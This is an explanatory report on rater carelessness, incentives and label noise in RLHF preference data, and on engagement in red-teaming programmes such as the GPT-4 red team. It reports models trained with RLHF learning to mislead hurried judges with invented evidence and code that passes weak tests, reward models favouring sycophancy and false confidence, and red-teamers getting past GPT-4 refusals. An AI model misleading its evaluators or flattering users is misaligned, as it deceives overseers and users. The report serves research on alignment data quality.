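When Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the PluriHarms raters with high inconsistency, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores averaging 13 points higher. Removing the inconsistent raters made the remaining verdicts stricter, so the inconsistency was not just random noise.

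The 18.6% figure probably overstates the effect of removing inconsistent raters, because it appears to add two separate results together. In the detailed analysis, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each of the 150 requests in PluriHarms. Verdicts changed for 17 requests, or about 11%, when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 requests when they drew only from the less consistent half.

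Their measure of inconsistency is also debatable. It compares how much a person's scores vary within a topic, such as self-harm, with how much they vary overall. A thoughtful rater could appear inconsistent by this measure after judging most questions about self-harm to be harmless pleas for help and a few to be dangerous. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

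Reportedly, inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of it. If so, more careful hiring won't solve the problem. A rater who has no opinion about a greeting won't form one by reading it more slowly or getting feedback on the results of their work. An "unsure" button might help by letting raters report that they have no opinion.

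Basic consistency checks are affordable. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% of a 10,000-item job at $0.50 an item adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

### Time and strain

A vendor can tell that something is wrong when a rater compares two 500-word answers in ten seconds. Longer times are harder to interpret. A rater who takes six minutes may have checked every fact or taken a break, and one who finishes in two may know the subject well. Someone who pastes the answers into a chatbot can easily wait a few minutes before submitting its choice.

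Time spent also predicts quality better in some tasks than in others. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) gave Mechanical Turk workers several kinds of tasks. Each extra minute spent proofreading was associated with 0.42 more typos found, but workers who took longer to transcribe handwriting or heavily accented speech were not noticeably more accurate.

Conditions that affect a whole workforce are even harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged stress, such as from reading about abuse and suicide, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If all of a vendor's raters changed this way, they would still agree with one another. In the paper's illustration, 20% of labels come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points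 more likely to choose the comforting answer. This shifts the overall preference by 3 percentage points, and collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't correct it.

Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than its size suggests. Nobody has measured the correlation between the labels of people in the same group, but if it were 0.1, the standard formula for clustered data would make 1,000 raters in groups of 200 equivalent to only about 48 independent raters.

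Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit of finished models. An auditor would collect 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral factual matters, and borderline cases where a model might refuse or offer support. Each model would answer every prompt at least five times. Software would measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how many validating statements it contains for each suggestion to seek help or try something practical. If strained raters had shaped a model, these features should be unusually strong in answers about distress and close to normal in factual ones.

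This is a framework for investigating a possible effect that has no direct evidence yet in preference rating. Most of what researchers know about psychological strain in this industry comes from content moderation. A model could also be comforting because its developer wanted it to be. The planned pilot, which would compare three versions of an open model called Tulu 3, would test whether the measurements are reliable but would not show what caused the results. Finding the cause would require controlled experiments or companies' records of individual raters, including what they had read, how long they had been working and how their choices changed during a shift.

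### Paying for accuracy

A company that can measure accuracy can pay raters for it, but the early evidence was discouraging. *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 social and financial incentive schemes for workers in an online labor market who were doing content analysis, a task that requires judgment. Most of the schemes made little difference. The workers did better than chance overall, but their accuracy depended heavily on the difficulty of the task.

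Four of those schemes tied a bonus to performance. The researchers presented the money as either a reward or a punishment, and judged answers against either a standard or other workers' answers. Only the threat of punishment for disagreeing with others produced a statistically clear improvement. But the bonus was just 3 cents on top of a 30-cent fee, so extra care may not have been worth the effort.

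Ho and colleagues tested larger amounts. They paid 1,000 people $0.50 each to proofread an article into which they had inserted 20 spelling mistakes. Some were offered another $1 if they found 75% of the mistakes other workers found, and they found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than people offered no bonus. Paying a $1 bonus regardless of accuracy produced the same improvement, but the total cost was $1.50 per person instead of $0.97.

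In a follow-up experiment, a 5-cent bonus had little effect, which may explain Shaw and colleagues' result. Requiring people to find 25% or 75% of the mistakes worked about equally well. Requiring them to find every mistake brought no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up.

The accuracy bonus also helped people spot small differences between pictures. It made little or no difference to transcription. People copying handwriting were already about 95% accurate, so they had little room to improve. People transcribing accented speech were only 75% accurate, but apparently couldn't make out the words however hard they tried. Ho and colleagues conclude that performance pay works when extra effort can improve the result, and advise employers to test this by comparing time and quality in a small trial.

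Rating includes tasks of both kinds. A bonus could motivate a rater to look up a suspicious citation, but it can't give a general rater the knowledge to judge a chemotherapy regimen. Ho and colleagues also found that higher flat pay improved proofreading, which differs from Mason and Watts's result. Ho and colleagues suggest that their workers didn't know how much they had to do to get paid, so a larger payment gave them more reason to do more than might be required.

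The form of the bonus also matters. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared a single bonus for passing a quality test with pay that rises steadily with measured quality, and calculated how far each falls short of what a company could achieve if it could observe care directly. As the number of inspected labels, n, grows, the shortfall shrinks like 1/√(n log n) for the single bonus and like 1/n for rising pay. Inspecting four times as many labels therefore cuts the shortfall to slightly less than half under the single bonus and to a quarter under rising pay. Earlier theory favored the single bonus, but it assumed that workers choose among a few fixed levels of effort, whereas real raters can always be slightly less careful.

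### The size of the penalty

Accuracy pay must also outweigh the gain from hurrying under a piece rate. Take the rater from the earlier example, who earns $0.50 for a comparison that takes four minutes with care or one minute without. Suppose that the company checks 5% of tasks, and that the rater fails 20% of the checks when working carefully and 40% when hurrying. If each failed check costs the rater a penalty F, careful and hurried work pay equally when:

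7.50 − 0.15F = 30 − 1.20F

The solution is F ≈ $21.43, or 43 times the fee for a comparison.

| Per hour | Careful | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 15 | 60 |
| Pay before penalties | $7.50 | $30.00 |
| Tasks checked | 0.75 | 3 |
| Checks failed | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| Average penalties | $3.21 | $25.71 |
| Pay after penalties | $4.29 | $4.29 |

A penalty slightly above $21.43 removes the gain from hurrying, but it also takes more than 40% of the careful rater's pay. Checking more tasks would allow smaller penalties, though the average deduction would stay the same. Clearer check items would help more. If careful raters failed 5% of these items and hurried raters still failed 40%, a penalty of about $19 would be enough, and careful raters would lose only 73 cents an hour.

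Replacing the penalty with a bonus for each check passed would reward hurrying. The hurried rater passes 1.8 checks an hour and the careful one only 0.6, because a rater who does more tasks also gets more checks. The bonus has to depend on the share of checks a rater passes, or the company has to stop paying by the task.

Few companies could fine people $21 for a mistake on a 50-cent task, so they are more likely to drop raters whose scores are poor. That is a heavy penalty for someone with steady, well-paid work, but a rater who expects the project to end next week loses little by being dropped.

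### When the AI is nearly always right

Many raters now review answers that an AI has already suggested. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that paying these raters for accuracy stops working as the AI improves. The paper builds on work by Bastani and Cachon, who described a simpler version of the problem.

If the AI is wrong on a share p of tasks and a careful check finds a share q of its errors, checking raises accuracy by only p × q. Suppose a careful check finds 80% of errors and takes two extra minutes, which the rater values at $1. Checking is then worthwhile for the rater only if each correct answer pays at least $1/(0.8p).

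| AI's error rate | Gain in accuracy from checking | Payment needed per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 points | $6.25 |
| 5% | 4 points | $25 |
| 1% | 0.8 points | $125 |

Ordinary check items don't solve this, because a rater can pass nearly all of them by accepting the AI's suggestions. Paying for agreement doesn't solve it either, since other raters will mostly be accepting the same suggestions. Yin and colleagues prove that the cost of sustaining effort grows without limit under any payment rule that depends only on accuracy. More complicated rules may slow the growth but can't stop it.

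Their solution is for the company to plant errors by replacing the AI's suggestion with a wrong one on a small, random share of tasks, and to pay a bonus to raters who correct it. If 5% of suggestions are planted errors and the bonus is $25, a rater who finds 80% of them earns an average of $1 per task by checking. That covers the two minutes spent checking, however accurate the AI normally is, and costs the company about $1 per task instead of $125.

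The planted errors have to resemble the AI's real ones, or raters will learn to spot the fakes and accept everything else. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes. A company also can't plant errors in the answers of a chatbot that a rater secretly consults. It could add tasks that chatbots are known to get wrong, such as the "stumpers" that vendors already pay people to write, but these may not be typical of the rest of the work.

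The proof assumes that raters care only about money and effort. A nurse reviewing suggested drug doses might check every one because a patient could get hurt. But if the last 99 were correct and nobody has ever told the nurse about an error caught in time, checking the hundredth may start to feel pointless. Telling raters which planted errors they caught would give them some evidence that they are paying attention, and telling them about the real errors they caught would show that their attention is needed.

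### Whether checks can replace a sense of impact

Checks can replace some of the motivation people get from knowing their work matters, as Burbano and Chiles's warning about random reviews suggested. Ho and colleagues' proofreaders found about 1.5 fewer mistakes when they heard that finding a single one would guarantee their basic payment, even though the purpose of the work was the same. This makes it more plausible that Chandler and Kapelner's workers became careless about discarded labels because nobody could check them.

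Payments can also weaken people's own reasons for doing good work. Ho and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students answered questions from IQ tests. A large enough payment for correct answers improved scores, but students offered a very small payment did worse than those offered nothing. Some psychologists think a token payment undermines enjoyment, pride or a sense of responsibility, though others dispute this. A rater who cares about the chatbot's users might react similarly to a bonus of a few cents.

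Researchers could settle the question for raters with an experiment that varies both the checks and what raters learn about the results of their work, but they have not run one. Checks may help most where there is a right answer, as with a citation or a drug dose, and developers may depend more on raters' own motivation where there isn't, as with tone.

How these checks affect raters may depend on what a company does with the results. A vendor that tells raters which checks they failed, and why, also gives them the error feedback that the planet hunters in Mao and colleagues' study lacked. If it uses the checks only to decide whom to drop, raters learn nothing from them except that their work is being monitored.

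## How careless labels change the trained model

When a company fails to catch careless raters, it trains the reward model on their labels. The damage depends on how many careless raters there are and what they do instead of reading. Random guesses mostly make training less efficient, but raters who always pick the longer answer can teach the model to prefer longer answers.

### Guessing

Suppose careful raters pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, and a quarter of all raters guess. The guessers are right half the time, so overall accuracy is:

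0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 50% = 72.5%

The better answer still wins, but by less. The Bradley–Terry formula, which turns scores into the chance of a vote, also works in reverse, so a share p of votes for answer A implies a score gap of:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

When the better answer gets 80% of the votes, the implied gap between the two answers' reward scores is 1.39. Guessing lowers the share to 72.5% and the gap to 0.97, but the reward model still ranks the answers correctly. Even if nine in ten raters guessed, the better answer would get 53% of the votes.

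The developer can make up for guessing by buying more labels. If accuracy is p, the share of labels that are right exceeds the share that are wrong by 2p − 1. This margin is 60% with careful raters and 45% when a quarter of them guess. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the number needed for the same precision grows as 1/(2p − 1)². When a quarter of the raters guess, the developer needs (0.60/0.45)², or about 1.8, times as many labels. The number needed rises steeply as accuracy approaches 50%. At 60% accuracy, the developer would need nine times as many labels as with careful raters.

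This rule gives a rough idea of how many extra labels secrecy might require. Chandler and Kapelner's workers were only 0.7 points less accurate at marking tumor cells when nobody told them the purpose. If not knowing the purpose lowered raters' accuracy from 80% to 79.3%, the developer would need about 5% more labels. A drop of 7.2 points, like the one among workers who thought their labels would be discarded, would require about 70% more.

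### Shortcuts

Suppose the better answer is also the shorter one, and 60% of careful raters prefer it. If a quarter of all raters always choose the longer answer, the better answer gets votes only from careful raters and loses with 0.75 × 60% = 45%. If that quarter had guessed at random instead, the better answer would have won with 57.5%.

More labels make this worse, because they make the wrong result more certain. The table shows how often the better answer would get a majority.

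| What the careless quarter does | With 101 votes | With 1,001 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| Chooses the longer answer | 16% | Under 0.1% |

In this example, the better answer loses its majority once more than a sixth of raters use the shortcut. A shortcut matters less when careful raters strongly agree. If 90% of them preferred the shorter answer, it would still win with 67.5% of the votes.

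Training can magnify a small bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if a bias moves raters from an even split to 53% in favor of one answer, the gap between the two answers' scores changes by 0.12. In the final step of RLHF, ideal training would multiply the language model's odds of writing that answer by e^(0.12/β), where β is the setting that keeps the model close to its starting point. With β at 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3, so a model that was equally likely to write either answer would write the favored one 77% of the time. Real training only approximates this ideal, so the effect could be smaller or larger.

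### Experiments with wrong labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) made an early measurement of the damage in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They used a large reward model to define which answers were better, then made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong. They trained small language models on these labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model, and checked how often each model's answers beat those it had given before this training.

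Until 30% of labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong, but it did harm at 50%. In the earlier example, a quarter of raters guess and 27.5% of labels are wrong, which is in the range where the damage is modest.

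Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of error, including mistakes that were more common when two answers were close in quality. All three did similar harm at the same error rate. But none made the simulated raters favor a particular type of answer, such as a longer one, so the experiment better represents raters who guess than raters who take shortcuts.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that wrong labels can damage a reward model without much effect on the usual test of its quality. That test measures how often the model gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. Wu trained two small reward models on about 160,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, after swapping some of the labels at random. Accuracy on the test fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, and by 4.5 points with 30% swapped.

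The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved with 16% of labels swapped in Wu's test of the smaller reward model and with 33% swapped in the test of the larger one. A random guess matches the original label half the time, so these figures correspond to about a third and two-thirds of raters guessing. Commercial reward models are usually much larger and may tolerate more errors, but Wu tested only two sizes.

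With more wrong labels, the scores also became more closely related to answer length. A reward model trained on completely random labels still tended to rank longer answers higher. It isn't clear why, since random labels contain no preference for length, but the result suggests that guessing can leave a model with a bias that no rater had.

Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When half the labels were swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random picks, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it got more answers to choose from. A developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the model was improving.

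In another test, Wu swapped 30% of the labels, concentrating on the closest calls. The resulting reward model reversed 40% of its choices, nearly as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random. When Wu swapped the clearest cases instead, the model reversed 23%. Gao and colleagues found that the kind of error made little difference, but their simulated raters did no worse than flip a coin on close calls, whereas Wu swapped the labels on all of them. Swapping them all teaches the model a consistent error, which resembles a rater taking a shortcut more than a rater guessing.

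A computer produced the wrong labels in both studies, so the results show what bad labels do to a model, but not that never learning what happened to their work makes raters label badly.

Wrong labels can also go unnoticed outside the laboratory. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the scores changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People discovered the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

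Raters may also fail to notice when a label doesn't match their choice. Wu had 50 people compare chatbot answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They didn't object in 91% of these cases. Some of their explanations still described the answer they had originally chosen. The page also showed only one answer, so people might notice the switch more often on a platform that displays both. Even so, a developer can't assume that asking raters for reasons will reveal a mistaken click.

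### How many real labels are wrong

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the human labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. If all of those were mistakes, the dataset would be close to the noise level at which Gao and colleagues saw performance fall sharply. But some of the noise may come from raters who honestly disagreed, applied different standards or had no real opinion.

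In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) gave 33 people from a graduate computer science course an hour of training and had them label 720 comparisons from Anthropic's data. Two people judged each comparison. They gave the same verdict on 59% of the comparisons and chose opposite answers on 19%. On the rest, one of them had no preference.

When the same people scored each answer separately, at a different time, their scores implied the same verdict as their direct comparison only 60% of the time. The comparisons that caused serious disagreement in one format were mostly different from those that caused it in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the difficulty of a comparison depends more on the format of the task than on the answers. A developer who blamed all of this disagreement on careless raters would replace many people for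 problems created by the task.

### Training methods that allow for errors

Engineers can correct for guessing if they know how common it is. If a quarter of raters guess and A receives 72.5% of the votes, the engineers can work out that 80% of careful raters chose A, which returns the score gap to 1.39. This removes the distortion, but the developer still needs the additional labels to reach the same precision.

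Real errors are less uniform, because raters make more of them on difficult comparisons. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore proposes using each comparison's content to estimate the chance that its label is wrong. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists several other training methods designed for random errors, and separate ones for deliberately corrupted labels.

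Developers can also discard doubtful labels. Gao and colleagues got better results after removing more than half their data and keeping only comparisons in which one answer was clearly better. This didn't help when errors were equally likely in every comparison, because the remaining labels were wrong just as often. They also identified the clear cases with the same reward model that had defined the right answers, and a real developer has no filter that reliable.

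These methods offer less protection against shortcuts. To adjust for a preference for length, an engineer would have to know how many raters choose longer answers without reading them, and how often the longer answer is better. The usual tests don't check whether a method can make this adjustment. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, swaps a random share of the labels, which is a standard procedure. A method could pass that test and still learn that longer answers are better.

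### Length, confidence and agreement

Experienced developers know that raters respond to more than quality. Lambert lists verbosity, formatting and flattery among the biases that can pass from preference data into the finished model. Another is prefix bias, in which the beginning of an answer influences the verdict too much. Raters who stop reading early would probably show this bias, but a good opening could also sway someone who reads to the end.

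It is hard to measure how much of a preference for length is a mistake. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people compared pieces of writing that researchers had deliberately made better or worse. They usually preferred the better ones, but about 66% of their advantage over chance was associated with length. The better pieces tended to be longer, so a rater who simply chose the longer piece would have looked quite accurate, but the raters may also have been rewarding useful detail.

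Raters may also favor answers that agree with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested reward models for this bias with questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave the endorsing responses a higher average score. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of several answers, endorsing answers became more common on those questions and less common on the others.

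They also prove that light training makes a model more agreeable exactly when the agreeable responses have the higher average score, so even random guessing could encourage flattery. Suppose raters compare one flattering response with ten honest ones. It gets 60% of the votes against nine of them, but only 1% against the tenth, which is an especially clear explanation of the user's mistake. Those votes imply that the flattering response scores 0.41 above each of the nine and 4.60 below the tenth, which puts it 0.09 below the honest average. If a quarter of raters guess, the leads shrink to 0.30 and the deficit to 1.88, which puts the flattering response 0.08 above the average. The guessers don't prefer flattery, but their votes obscure how strongly careful raters preferred the tenth honest response.

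This bias could also arise without careless rating. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find an agreeable answer more supportive, or may share the user's misconception. A rater who shares the misconception could read both answers closely and still choose the wrong one.

### Whether the biases persist

These biases remain in recent reward models, but not always in the same direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including some of the best publicly available, on school math problems. The researchers paired a wrong answer with a correct answer of about the same length, then with a correct answer nearly three times as long. An older model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually picked the correct answer when it was longer. Several newer models became less accurate when the correct answer was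 longer. Their developers had trained them on data chosen to remove a preference for longer answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

All five models also penalized expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. They scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was stated with doubt. A chatbot trained with such a reward model would be rewarded for sounding certain when it is guessing.

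Fein and colleagues reduced the reward model's length and confidence biases by finding the patterns of internal activity associated with each and removing them. The bias toward agreeing with the user was harder to remove this way, probably because it depends on the whole conversation rather than on a simple feature of the answer.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tries to correct reward models that favor features such as multiple paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test made from real users' votes in which people preferred the shorter or more plainly formatted answer. Those votes show that people don't always prefer long, polished answers, and a reward model can be more biased toward them than the people it is supposed to imitate.

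Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The same training without the penalty left its confidence and accuracy roughly unchanged. The researchers also reviewed 30 published attempts to correct biases in preference training and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out a similar substitution. So a developer who knows that raters have been choosing longer answers can't safely fix the problem just by penalizing length.

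### Answers that pass a quick check

Training on hurried judgments could also produce a model whose mistakes are harder for hurried people to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with 35 freelancers and 10 university students. The freelancers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text, and the students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

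The researchers trained two models to answer reading-comprehension questions. One was trained with a reward model based on judgments of similar answers, and the other with a reward model based on votes from users of a public chatbot site. For programming, they rewarded a model for passing two simple tests, because the students usually checked programs with a few simple tests. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers.

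| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with chatbot users' votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after RLHF, but people approved more of them. The models had become better at inventing evidence and making consistent arguments for wrong answers, and they wrote faulty programs that passed the students' tests. Laziness doesn't explain the results, because the freelancers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

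However, the experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it cut the texts so short that, in 86% to 88% of cases, the model lacked the information it needed to work out the right answer. The reward models didn't receive the texts, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being right. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

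Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used chatbot users' votes, this time with the full texts and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. They didn't repeat the part with human judges or retest the other two versions. Wen told them that the reward models' limited information was part of the design, though the original paper doesn't mention it.

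Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. They may be a better guide to what happens when raters don't check the facts, because a reward model without access to the text is in much the same position as a rater who judges an argument without opening the source. Time limits can put conscientious raters in that position too. The freelancers had three minutes for texts that averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) and would take about 15 minutes to read.

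## Engagement among invited and in-house red-teamers

A company can check a rater's work by comparing their labels with other labels, but a red-teamer may have nothing to hand in, whether they were careful or careless. Red-teamers usually get open-ended instructions because developers want them to find failures that nobody has thought of, and nobody knows how many flaws a model has. If a tester spends a week on a model and reports finding nothing dangerous, the developer can't tell from the report whether the model withstood a thorough attack or the tester barely tried.

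Conversation logs show how many things a tester tried and how varied they were. This would be enough to identify someone who did no work, but not to determine what a more motivated tester would have thought of.

Imagine a flaw that each engaged tester has a 5% chance of finding, independently of the others. The chance that n engaged testers all miss it is:

0.95ⁿ

Thirty engaged testers would miss the flaw 21% of the time. If half of them lost interest and contributed nothing, the remaining 15 would miss it 46% of the time. In a model with 20 such flaws, the full team would miss about four on average and the 15 would miss about nine.

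The developer may also become too confident. If it initially thought there was a 50% chance that the model had a particular flaw of this kind, it should lower its estimate to 18% after 30 engaged testers search and find nothing, but only to 32% after 15 do. A developer that knows how many people it invited, but not how many made an effort, could easily use the lower figure when the higher one is right.

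Extra effort can make up for missing people. If the 15 who remained worked hard enough to double their individual chances of finding the flaw to 10%, they would together miss it 21% of the time, about as often as the full team. But testers with similar backgrounds tend to try similar things, so their chances aren't fully independent, and thirty of them may find little more than ten would.

### Attacks by crowdworkers

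In an early Anthropic project, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks on chatbots from 324 American crowdworkers between November 2021 and June 2022 (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for the rest.

These numbers don't measure engagement. A worker who made 20 thoughtful attempts may have been more useful than one who made 600, and Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers were much better than others at getting harmful answers. Pay probably explains some of the volume. Most of the workers came from Mechanical Turk and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Some kept reusing the same sentence with only a word or two changed, and the researchers attribute this repetition to the piece rate.

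The workers had been told that their attacks would help make AI less harmful, and the researchers report that this mission motivated them, though some evidently still padded their output. They knew the purpose of their work but had little information about how it was used, since they didn't know which of several models they were attacking.

Ganguli and colleagues kept the instructions loose. They gave workers a short list of example topics, asked them to be creative, and had them write down a plan before each attack. None of the workers tried to get harmful computer code, although the models had learned some programming. The researchers could have suggested it, but they worried that detailed instructions would discourage original ideas, and they say the right balance is unclear. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found a type of attack that didn't appear in any of the crowdworkers'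 tens of thousands of attempts.

It was also hard to say which attacks had worked. Three people reviewed each of 1,000 attacks and rated its success on a five-point scale. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was low, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.32, which rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Even when a developer can reproduce an attack, people may disagree about whether the answer is harmful, which complicates error feedback.

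### The GPT-4 red team

OpenAI recruited academics and other professionals to test GPT-4 in 2022, before its public release. In *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times report, Murgia (2023) describes a team of 50 people who each spent between 10 and 40 hours testing the model over six months. Most of the members interviewed said they earned about $100 an hour.

The most critical account comes from Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur whose company, Waymark, was an OpenAI customer. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023), he recalls that there were about 30 participants, that only half were engaged, and that most had little skill at writing prompts. He says OpenAI gave them little direction, coaching or feedback, and didn't tell them when it planned to release the model.

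In a longer account, on a podcast excerpted by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Labenz said that one tester had reported that the new model was no better than GPT-3, a much weaker predecessor. Labenz was sure the tester was using it badly and posted a better way to ask the question, but OpenAI's staff rarely offered such help. A tester in this position could work hard and still wrongly conclude that the model wasn't capable of anything dangerous. Feedback on such errors would have improved the test even if it hadn't increased anyone's motivation.

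Later, OpenAI gave the team a version that was supposed to refuse harmful requests. Labenz found its refusals easy to get around. When he reported this, staff asked whether he was using the right version and said they couldn't reproduce the problem. He also asked what conditions the model had to meet before release, and how OpenAI would control more powerful successors. They told him they had a plan but couldn't discuss it. He took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board, and the company then removed him from the red team for talking to people outside it.

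Labenz was unpaid, but he says he worked 80 hours a week for two months, about 700 hours in total. If the other 49 people in Murgia's account worked 10 to 40 hours each, he did between a quarter and three-fifths of the testing. For a while he wrote about half the posts in the team's Slack channel.

His estimate that half the team was engaged is only an impression. Someone who tested carefully for ten hours and wrote one report might have looked idle to a person who was in the channel all day. He was also there for only part of the six months, which may be why he remembers a smaller team.

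Other members saw their work make a difference. Paul Röttger, a co-founder of a company that detects toxic content, tested whether GPT-4 would produce material such as terrorist recruitment messages. According to *'The risk surface is massive'* (Smith, 2023), he reported harmful answers, OpenAI dealt with the problems, and the model refused the same prompts when he tried them later. This is outcome feedback, though it doesn't show that the fix would work against different prompts. Lauren Kahn, who tested the model's usefulness for cyberattacks on military systems, also found its answers considerably safer over time. Many of the members who spoke to Murgia considered OpenAI's safety assessment rigorous.

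Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, had less encouraging results. She found that even later versions of the model stereotyped marginalized groups, and that it invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English. Testers who spoke only English couldn't have discovered the problem in Farsi, however diligent they were.

The kind of flaw may explain some of the difference between these accounts. Röttger and Kahn could see for themselves when the model became safer, because it started refusing or gave less dangerous answers. Bias is harder to fix and to check. Labenz wanted to know about the company's plans, which retesting would not have revealed.

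Retesting would also have been of little use for the risks that worried Aviv Ovadya, a team member and researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* (2023), he argued that testing should also cover the model's effects on public institutions and trust. He proposed "violet teaming", which would use the technology to help defend those institutions. He criticized the scope of the testing, not how OpenAI treated the testers. But if developers followed his advice, testers would find it even harder to know whether they had helped, since damage to public trust might take years to appear and have many causes.

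We can't conclude that OpenAI's silence caused people to lose interest, because neither OpenAI nor the other companies whose red-teamers appear in this section randomly chose who would get feedback. Staff may have responded more to specialists whose reports were easy to act on, or engaged testers may have been more likely to recheck their old prompts. Some people may also have planned from the start to contribute only ten hours.

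Labenz's behavior is evidence that hearing little from a developer doesn't always make testers work less. He says OpenAI's apparent lack of urgency was one reason he dropped his other work to test the model. He also wrote that he probably wouldn't have worked nearly as hard if he had known that Microsoft Research was studying GPT-4 too. So information about a project can reduce a tester's effort if it reassures them that somebody else is dealing with the problem.

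He eventually learned more about the results by using OpenAI's public products. When the company launched ChatGPT with a weaker model, he found its safeguards far more effective than those he had tested, so he gave OpenAI more credit. But a prompt from his red-teaming, which got the model to help with targeted phishing, worked on every version of GPT-4 until November 2023.

### What OpenAI does with findings

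Two years later, OpenAI described a more orderly process in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). Staff first choose the testers and the model versions those testers will see. They then give the testers access to the model, along with instructions that may describe what it can do, its existing safeguards, the risks that matter most and how to record results. Testers looking for unfamiliar risks often get open-ended instructions, while others test for specific threats.

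Testers usually record the prompt and the answer, the type of problem, its severity and their reasons for that rating. After testing, staff decide whether each example breaks an existing policy or requires a new one. This is more direction than Labenz remembers getting, but the paper describes OpenAI's procedures rather than how testers experienced them.

Some findings had clear consequences. Testers found that GPT-4o, a model that can speak, occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI used their data to develop safeguards and a test for unwanted voices. Testers of DALL·E 3, an image generator, found gaps in its defenses against misleading, sexual and self-harm images. Staff then had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on the testers' examples and used an automated classifier to check how the system handled them.

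A good prompt can become part of a test that OpenAI repeats on later models. Many testers would presumably like to know when this happens to one of their prompts, but the steps that Ahmad and colleagues describe don't include telling them. OpenAI does publish some findings in its system cards, where testers might recognize their own work.

Ahmad and colleagues explain that details of a little-known attack could help people misuse a model. That is a good reason not to share one tester's methods with others, but OpenAI could still tell a tester when it has fixed a problem they reported, because that tester already knows how the attack works. The paper also calls for outside standards on what should happen when testers discover a risk. With such standards, Labenz might have had an answer to his question about the conditions for release.

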